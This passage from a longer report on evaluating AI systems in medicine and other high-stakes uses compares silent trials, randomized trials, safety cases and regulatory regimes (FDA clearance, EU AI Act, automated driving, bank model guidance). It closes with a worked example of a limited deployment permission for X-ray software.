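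| Randomized trial | Nobody, within the trial's entry rules | Harm or lack of benefit on the chosen outcome | Rare harms, slow effects, faults in later versions | "Using it this way reduced deaths by this much here." |
| Limited release with monitoring | Nobody, within limits the operator sets | Rarer failures, gaming, gradual decline | Errors nobody records | "In 50,000 decisions under these limits, we found 12 serious errors." |

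The order is only rough, because the designs are suited to different questions. If doctors in a randomized trial ignore a good alarm, the trial will find no benefit, and a silent test is needed to show that the alarm itself works. A trial with 10,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one person in 50,000. None of these designs reveals much about fraud or attacks unless somebody attempts them during the test.

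Even the modest claim in the second row can be too strong. In Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, the researchers Visar Berisha and Julie Liss write that, surprisingly, published medical models built on more data tend to report lower accuracy. They attribute this to developers adjusting models after seeing the held-out results, and to disappointing models going unpublished. Both problems inflate scores most when the dataset is small.

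### Silent mode on live cases

A silent test, which runs a model on new patients without showing doctors its predictions, can catch failures that a test on held-out data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a held-out fifth of the original images. When the team tested it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

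The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team first gave the model each child's age and which side the kidney was on. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and their pixel data differed even after the same cropping and adjustment. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC on the same patients rose to 0.85.

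The held-out images couldn't have exposed this fault, because they came from the same collection of JPEGs. An external validation might have missed it too, if the other hospital had also supplied JPEGs. The 0.85 probably overstates performance slightly, since the team found the fix by testing changes on those same patients. But they then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also received age and side.

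A silent test doesn't show how staff would respond to the output, and it still leaves some outcomes missing. If the software would approve a loan applicant whom staff refuse, the lender never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. In the kidney study, an obstruction counted as real if the child eventually had surgery for it, so the model was partly predicting what surgeons would decide.

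*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the patients' actual conditions. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the kidney study and the review, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

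A few months of live cases may not include any difficult ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* therefore requires developers to also run stress tests before staff see any output, for example on scans badly distorted by metal implants.

### How often researchers use the stronger designs

*Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery* (Wurm, Ertel and Laue, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI for fractures and similar injuries. In 124 (85%), the researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as its training data. The other 22 (15%) used outside data. Two studies were prospective, and none was a randomized trial.

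Five of the studies (about 3.4%) described a model already in routine use. At least three of those five reported no prospective test, though another paper may report one. The shares are approximate because a single reviewer screened the top 500 results from an AI search tool, but many studies would have to be misclassified to change the overall finding.

In a broader count, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025 (*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*).

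| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style questions | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Randomized trials (included in the row above) | 19 | 0.4% |

A language model helped sort the studies, so the counts may contain some errors. Not all of the studies needed a stronger design, since an exam is enough to test whether a model can pass it. But few of them can support a claim about patient care.

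There is even less published evidence on monitoring after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which monitored a system in live use. The review included only peer-reviewed work, so it omits unpublished checks by hospitals and vendors.

Some failures take a long time to show. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to spot adenomas (precancerous growths) during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. But a short trial that only measures doctors while they use AI couldn't detect a loss of skill.

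### Epic's Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

Stronger tests sometimes favour the system. Epic's deterioration model, which scores patients' risk of getting seriously worse, had about the same average AUC in outside studies as in Epic's own. These results show that the model ranks patients by risk fairly well, but not that using it helps them live longer.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes an NEJM AI study of deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate was 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the warning system and 18.6% afterwards. After adjusting for differences in risk, the researchers estimated an 18% reduction in the odds of death.

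The reduction in the odds is larger, about 24%, when calculated from the raw percentages. So roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement seems to come from patients who were at lower risk to begin with. An 18% reduction would still be a large effect, taking mortality from 23.1% to about 20% and saving about one life for every 30 high-risk patients.

The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. Staffing, other treatments and the mix of illnesses can change over the same period. Hospitals also tend to introduce an alarm together with a new procedure for responding to it, and the procedure may help by itself. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* studied a hospital that introduced a team to treat deteriorating patients, without any AI. Deaths there fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges, a relative drop of 11%.

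The group of "high-risk" patients can also change. For example, nurses who know about an alarm may measure vital signs more often, so more patients with mild problems get at least one high score. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, adding 242 milder patients who all survive lowers the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anybody. There's no sign that this happened on such a scale, and risk adjustment would remove some of the effect, but the possibility is a reason to report deaths among all inpatients too.

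A hospital group that can't randomize patients has better options than a plain before-and-after comparison. It can switch the alarm on at a few hospitals at a time and compare them with those still waiting. It can also compare patients who score just below and just above the alarm's threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital set the same index to alert a patient's nurse and doctor at a score of 65, after which they met and went through a checklist. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is nearly as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. The comparison therefore removes most of the other differences between the two groups, although the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

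Hospital alerts can be tested in randomized trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Significantly fewer patients in the alert group died within 90 days. This makes it more plausible that the Deterioration Index saved lives, but the trial tested a different alarm with a different response. For the 11 hospitals, there is good evidence that high-risk patients did better after the Index was launched, but only moderate evidence that the Index was the reason.

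### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read the images and to mark suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes.

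| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if it raised this rate by no more than 20%. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20, but the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer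 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so the AI group's extra 1.2 diagnoses per 1,000 were probably cancers that went unnoticed in the other group for the whole two years. Finding a slow cancer early may save a life later, or it may lead to treatment for something that would never have caused harm. The trial can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind, because its endpoints included neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis.

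This is still far better evidence than an AUC on stored images. It supports the claim that the Swedish programme could cut its reading work by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers. It doesn't support dropping radiologists, since every mammogram was read by at least one. In a news release quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers says the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure of radiologists' workloads.

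Other mammography studies tested different uses of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single reader. The review includes a pooled figure for the three detection results, with advice not to use it. A hospital would do better to find the study that matches how it plans to use AI.

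### Fixing the question before the test

MASAI's 20% margin shows why testers should set the pass mark before they see any results. With a 15% margin, MASAI would have failed on the same data. If the researchers had picked the margin afterwards, nobody could tell whether they had picked it to get a pass. Testers should write down at least five things in advance.

The first step is to define the conditions of use: the people, the site, the software version, who sees the output and what they are supposed to do in response.

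Test results also depend on the unit of scoring. The sepsis alarm at Tufts did far better when scored per hospital stay than per prediction, so a vendor who can choose the unit after the test can report the better number.

Whether a result is good depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The second silent trial of the kidney model included 75 images of obstructed kidneys and 636 of others. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model caught about 73 obstructions, missed about 2 and raised about 293 false alarms. That is better than flagging nobody only if missing an obstruction is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Kwong and colleagues had a sensible reason for aiming for a sensitivity of 90%, which was that their clinical experts considered misses particularly harmful, but they didn't put a number on the harm of a false alarm.

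The fourth item is a minimum performance for each important subgroup, with enough cases to check it. Kwong and colleagues found a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup that had any obstructed kidneys. But the 100% for girls is based on six obstructed kidneys, so the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. The 100% for children with swelling on both sides is based on only one. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity in a group is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 independent cases with no misses. A hospital that sees six a year can't meet that standard by itself, so it has to pool its data with others or admit that it doesn't know whether sensitivity in that group reaches 90%.

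The last item is a stopping rule, which limits when testers may end the test and what they may conclude. If a product has no effect, a tester who analyzes the data once at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. A tester who analyzes the data five times at even intervals, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Testers can analyze the data early if the plan accounts for the extra analyses. MASAI had a scheduled safety check after the first 80,033 women, and the trial continued because AI-supported reading had not found fewer cancers.

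A limited release needs a rule for when to stop. For example, a benefits agency might plan to switch its software off after three wrongful payment stops in the first 1,000 decisions. If the true rate is one in 1,000, which the agency can accept, this rule has an 8% chance of halting the release unnecessarily. If the rate is five in 1,000, it has an 88% chance of halting the release. The rule works only if someone checks for wrongful stops instead of waiting for complaints.

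*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of software that looks for eye damage without a specialist checking its result. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the trial's prespecified endpoints.

### Safety cases

No single test covers everything a high-stakes buyer needs to know, so someone has to combine the results of several. A safety case can do this in a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with one overall claim, splits it into narrower claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have written safety cases for decades.

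A benefits agency might claim that for the next six months, in one region, its software will wrongly stop fewer than one payment in 1,000, and that staff will restore any such payment within a week. The case could look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software rarely makes this error on current claims | 3,000 random claims in silent mode, with no wrongful stops |
| No large group of claimants fares much worse | Error rates by group, with enough cases in each |
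| Staff find and reverse errors within a week | An exercise with planted errors, including persuasive ones |
| The agency will notice if performance declines | A monthly audit of random decisions, with a stopping rule |

Laying out the argument lets a critic challenge a specific step, which is hard to do with a set of test reports. It also shows how doubts about individual claims combine. If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 81%.

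Hospitals already use results from silent tests in safety cases. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes chest X-ray software that ran in silent mode in Britain's National Health Service. The team used the findings to adjust the software's settings and prepare a safety case under DCB0160, a health service standard for managing the risks of software in use.

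The known weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias. The author usually works for the organization that wants to sell or use the system, knows which conclusion the organization needs, and looks for evidence that supports it. That evidence may be accurate but prove little, because a test supports a claim only to the extent that the system would have failed the test if the claim were false.

Suppose a reviewer initially gives a system a 50% chance of being safe. If 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones pass a certain test, a pass raises that chance to only 54%. Passing five independent tests of that kind raises it to about 70%. Passing a single harder test, which 95% of safe systems but only 5% of unsafe ones pass, raises it from 50% to 95%. Many easy passes can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than one hard pass, even when every result is reported honestly.

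In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

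A partial remedy is to have an independent reviewer argue that the system is unsafe, with access to both the failed and the successful tests. Whoever writes the safety case can also state beside each claim, before the test, which result would disprove it. If no plausible result would, the evidence doesn't belong in the case. But a reviewer can only raise the dangers they think of, and one paid by the developer may not look hard for them.

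## What regulators ask for, and what that evidence covers

A regulator can be the sceptical outsider that a safety case needs, but regulators differ widely in how much evidence they see before people start using a system. They also differ in what they compare the system with. The table covers four sets of rules as of late 2026.

| | What has to happen before use | What the system has to match | What this leaves untested |
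|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The regulator clears the device | Usually an earlier device | Performance at the buyer's hospital, benefit to patients |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (duties not yet in force) | The provider tests the system and, for most listed uses, checks its own compliance | Accuracy levels that the provider declares | Whether those levels are good enough for a particular office |
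| Automated driving | UN and UK rules: an authority approves the system. US federal rules: no approval | UN and UK rules: a careful, competent driver. US federal rules: no driving standard | Rare crashes, faults in later software |
| US bank models | The bank normally validates the model itself | The bank's own objectives | Applicants the bank refused |

### Clearance of US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell medical software that counts as a device. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, which doesn't necessarily require tests on patients. The manufacturer may then sell the product across the country for the stated purpose.

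*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 97% of which had taken this route.

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices |
|---|---|
| Randomized | 12 |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 |
| Retrospective | 193 |
| A study of unstated design | 259 |
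| Explicitly none | 218 |
| No information either way | 180 |

At least 53 devices, or 6%, had a prospective study. The share would be 54% if every device with an unclear entry also had one, which is very unlikely, but the public record doesn't rule it out. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found 53 devices with prospective data, out of 691 cleared by 2023, and only six with a randomized trial.

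*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives a later count, up to December 2025. It links 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, four of which were retrospective. Three trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The researchers found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that no summary cites. They also accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight, because the FDA doesn't publish all its monitoring information.

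The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that the evidence for many AI devices comes mainly from retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

Some software is deployed without FDA clearance. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission because it gives wellness recommendations. Epic's sepsis alarm also spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

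### Missing validation and early recalls

If clearance lets weak devices through, some of them should be recalled soon afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

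About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Only about 3.4% of the AI devices had been recalled by then. A recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, as well as a withdrawal.

The link between missing validation and recalls may partly reflect the type of device. Windecker and colleagues' figures imply that about 12% of products combining software with a physical device had a recall, compared with about 2% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. If makers of scanners and monitors also report fewer clinical studies, perhaps because the AI is a small part of the machine, that alone would create some association between missing validation and recalls.

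Among recalled devices, those with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recalls each, about the same as the 1.9 for those with only retrospective validation. The study therefore doesn't show that prospective testing prevents recalls, though it gives some reason to distrust a device with no clinical validation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

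### Updates after clearance

Most AI devices stay fixed after clearance, because a retrained model is a different product and may need a new application. The FDA now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes covered by the plan then need no new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

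*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developers had to show that the new version was not worse than the old one by more than an allowed margin in any subgroup.

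Losses within that margin can add up over several updates. If a plan lets each version's sensitivity fall up to 2 percentage points below the previous version's, a device could drop from 90% to 80% after five updates without failing a test. A fixed minimum, such as the original target, limits the total loss, but a device that started at 90% could still fall to a minimum of 80%. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent most of this decline.

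Under *AEGIS*, a framework that researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute published in October 2026, developers would set rules in advance for when to approve a new version of a model, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm covers the version already in use, since keeping an old model can also be dangerous. According to Newsbeast, the researchers tried the framework on historical intensive-care data and brain scans, so it is still untested on live hospital data.

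### Watching devices in use

The US has a database for reports of harm from medical devices, but *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline isn't a reportable event. If software that used to miss 10 tumours out of 100 starts to miss 20, each extra miss looks like the earlier ones. To see the change, somebody has to compare the software's outputs with the eventual diagnoses.

In its request for comment, the FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers how they do this and what makes them investigate, but it didn't set any new requirement. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, first drafted in January 2025, was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

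In August 2026 the FDA also published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper described on its webpage as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the main idea is to assess such devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then have to confirm that it works in realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records or a silent test to a randomized trial, depending on the risk.

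### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decision than medical device law. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and pricing of life and health insurance. A company may sell a system for these uses if it meets a set of duties:

- **Risk management:** The provider has to identify foreseeable risks and keep revising that assessment. It must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.
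- **Accuracy and robustness:** Both must be "appropriate" to the purpose, and the instructions must state the accuracy the buyer can expect. The Act sets no minimum figure.
- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias by name.
- **Monitoring:** The provider has to collect data on performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents to the authorities.

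The Act also lets providers test some unfinished systems in real conditions, normally for up to six months. They need a plan, approval from the authorities and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act doesn't require a field test, so a provider could meet the testing duty with a good retrospective study.

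For most uses on the list, including credit and benefits, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the evidence before launch. The oversight duty also concerns whether a person is able to step in. A benefits official who is able to reject a wrong answer may still accept it, as doctors did in the trials.

A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. A provider that writes "periodic retraining on new data" might therefore claim that the original assessment covers almost any new model.

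None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready. Laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety still apply.

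The American counts of device evidence would also be hard for outsiders to repeat in Europe. Newsbeast describes a study that examined 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database and found 386 products that use AI. The researchers could identify only 28 of these as AI products from the database alone.

### Automated driving

Countries that use the United Nations' vehicle rules approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In 2021, UN Regulation 157 applied this process to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 kilometres per hour and later up to 130. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and runs tests on tracks and roads. Negotiators have since drafted wider rules for automated driving, which they planned to adopt in June 2026. The draft adds a full safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring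 of vehicles in use.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. The government may authorize a self-driving vehicle, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives. The safety principles must be designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can demand data and suspend an authorization, and special inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. The government planned to allow small passenger services under a separate permit first, and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

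American manufacturers do not need federal approval to sell a vehicle. They certify themselves that it meets the national safety standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes and lights and include no driving test. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, with the most serious due within days. The agency can then investigate and order a recall.

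Companies don't have to include miles driven in these reports. The reports also leave out incidents without a collision, such as Waymo's school-bus violations. Some states add their own controls. California requires companies to have a permit, which it can restrict, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways.

The UN and UK approach relies more on evidence from before launch, while American federal rules depend almost entirely on what happens afterwards. Neither can establish before launch that the death rate will be very low, because no feasible test includes enough driving. The advantage of prior approval is that someone outside the company reads the safety case while it is still cheap to change the car.

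### Bank models after SR 11-7

From 2011, the main American guidance on bank models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. It covered models used for purposes such as lending, pricing and detecting money laundering. Its best-known demand was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced that letter but kept effective challenge. Banks should check a model's design, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. They should also validate vendor models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers extra controls.

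A bank doesn't generally need a regulator's approval to start using a lending model, and the new guidance isn't enforceable. The regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG explains that they will instead criticize a bank when its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

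Much of what could go wrong with an automated lending decision lies outside this evidence:

- The guidance doesn't require a bank to find out how many refused applicants would have repaid.
- The regulators define model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences". A wrongly refused borrower may cost the bank very little, though discrimination law still protects some of these applicants.
- Fixed if-then rules without a statistical theory behind them don't count as a model. Rules like those in Michigan's fraud system would be exempt.
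- Generative and agentic AI are outside the scope, so a bank has to decide for itself how to control a language model that reads loan applications. KPMG reports that the regulators planned to ask for information on such systems.

### Writing the permission for one system

Buyers most need a statement of what the system is allowed to do in their own setting. None of the four regimes routinely produces one, but a hospital or agency can write its own.

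Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that spots a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. The file contains a retrospective study at that hospital and one other, in which the software caught 93% of collapsed lungs in adults. It also contains a three-month silent test at the buyer's hospital, with 6,000 X-rays and 60 collapsed lungs. The software flagged 51 of the 60 (85%), along with 238 X-rays that showed no collapsed lung. It caught 42 of 46 on the hospital's fixed machines, but 9 of 14 on portable bedside machines.

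This evidence supports a permission along the following lines, for six months:

| Term | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults whose X-ray comes from a fixed machine | The result for bedside machines is poor and rests on 14 cases |
| Task | Moving flagged X-rays to the front of the reading queue | More than four in five flags are false, so a flag shouldn't start treatment |
| Human role | A radiologist reads every X-ray, flagged or not, within the current time limit | The software misses some collapsed lungs |
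| Monitoring | Staff count misses from radiologists' reports and from patients who return within a week | The radiologist may overlook the same cases as the software |
| Withdrawal | Back to silent mode after 6 misses in a block of 30 collapsed lungs | The software may have got worse |
| Changes | Back to silent mode after a new software version, X-ray machine or image format | The test covered only the present set-up |

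If the software misses 9% of collapsed lungs, as it did on the fixed machines, any block of 30 cases has about a 5% chance of triggering the withdrawal rule through bad luck. If it misses 25%, the chance is about 80%. Thirty cases should take about two months to collect, so a serious decline would probably show up within the six months.

This amount of evidence is enough for such a modest task. The software flagged about three of 65 X-rays a day, so moving those up the queue makes the other patients wait only slightly longer. The FDA's discussion paper similarly rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq.

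Several claims that a vendor might want to make go beyond the file:

- "Patients get treated sooner." Nobody changed the queue during the silent test, so it can't show this.
- "An X-ray without a flag is clear." The software missed nine collapsed lungs in three months. If nobody had read the unflagged X-rays, those patients might have gone home.
- "It catches at least 90% of cases on fixed machines." A result of 42 out of 46 is compatible with anything from about 80% to 97%.
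- "It works at both hospitals." The second hospital supplied only old images, and its live images may reach the software in a different form.
- "It works for children." Neither study included any.

The hospital can widen the permission later. For example, it could keep the software in silent mode on the bedside machines until the software has run on another 50 cases of collapsed lung there. At the current rate, that would take almost a year, but a second hospital could shorten the wait by sharing its cases.

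### Whether to require more evidence before launch

A stricter regulator would ask for a trial before allowing even this much. The main objection is that patients who would benefit would have to wait. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules, too strict or too loose, could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses, including device makers, so it has a stake in the rules, but the risk it describes is real. Also, by the time a two-year trial of software ends, the vendor may have replaced the version under test.

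Abulibdeh and colleagues, by contrast, warn that an AI device can enter the market by resembling an older one that may itself have had little testing, whereas new drugs need clinical trials before approval. They argue that companies have little reason to run trials voluntarily, because investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that a system is beneficial, b its yearly benefit if so, and h its yearly harm if not. A trial delays the launch by W years. Without a trial, a harmful system stays in use for D years before somebody notices and stops it. If the trial always gives the right answer, waiting is better when

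(1 − p) × h × D > p × b × W.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of saving 10 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 10 deaths a year, and a trial takes two years. Waiting for the trial leads to an average of 0.6 × 10 × 2 = 12 preventable deaths. Launching now leads to an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 deaths for each year that the harm would go unnoticed. Launching is therefore much better if monitoring would reveal the harm within six months (at most 2 deaths on average), but waiting is better if the harm would go unnoticed for five years (20 deaths).

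The case for an early launch therefore depends on how good the monitoring is. For generative AI, the FDA has asked whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). In a pilot called TEMPO, some companies already collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization, MedTech Dive reports. One of them offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

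The exchange looks reasonable for the X-ray software, since a radiologist's report on every image soon reveals most of its misses. It looks much worse for a system that refuses loans or stops benefits, where errors can stay hidden. Michigan's automated fraud findings continued for nearly two years, and Australia calculated debts from averaged income for about four. A regulator that treats both kinds of system alike will probably be too strict with the first or too lenient with the second.

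Some options also fall between a full trial and an open launch. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Introducing a system in stages across a hospital group gives some patients early access while keeping a comparison group.

### Comparing the system with the existing human process

Supporters of faster approval often say that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people who do the job now. Doctors miss tumours, clerks lose forms, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. If an office gets 8% of its decisions wrong, rejecting a system that gets 5% wrong would leave more people with wrong decisions.

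Nobody usually knows how often human officials are wrong either, so it is unfair to demand an error rate only for the software. But an unknown human error rate doesn't show that the software's rate is lower. To compare them, the agency has to give both the same random cases and have someone investigate the right answers without knowing whether the software or an official made each decision.

The agency should also count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to correct them. Suppose that out of 10,000 claims, clerks get 800 wrong and software gets 500 wrong. If claimants can talk to the clerk and half of the clerks' errors get fixed, 400 remain. If only a tenth of the software's errors get fixed, because the letters give no reasons and nobody answers the phone, 450 remain, so the software leaves more people with a wrong decision even though it made fewer errors at first. In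 this example the agency could fix this by giving claimants the same help as before, and the software would then be clearly better.

Choosing which human drivers to compare an automated system with is also difficult. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, but the British standard refers to careful and competent ones. The average is a sensible standard for deciding whether a technology reduces harm overall, but a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober, attentive driver may reasonably want the higher standard.

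Weaker evidence can be enough in places where the existing process is worse. If a rural hospital has no radiologist at night and no tool to flag X-rays, nobody with specialist training looks at them until morning. A tool that catches 85% of collapsed lungs could help there, as long as the night staff don't treat an unflagged image as normal. The hospital would still need to check how staff respond to the tool, because those who used to phone a colleague when in doubt might stop.

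Properly comparing an automated system with humans takes more evidence than American device clearance requires. The substantial equivalence standard compares a new device with an old one, and both could be worse than a doctor working alone. Supporters of faster approval ask for a comparison with humans, and the Swedish mammography trial made one.
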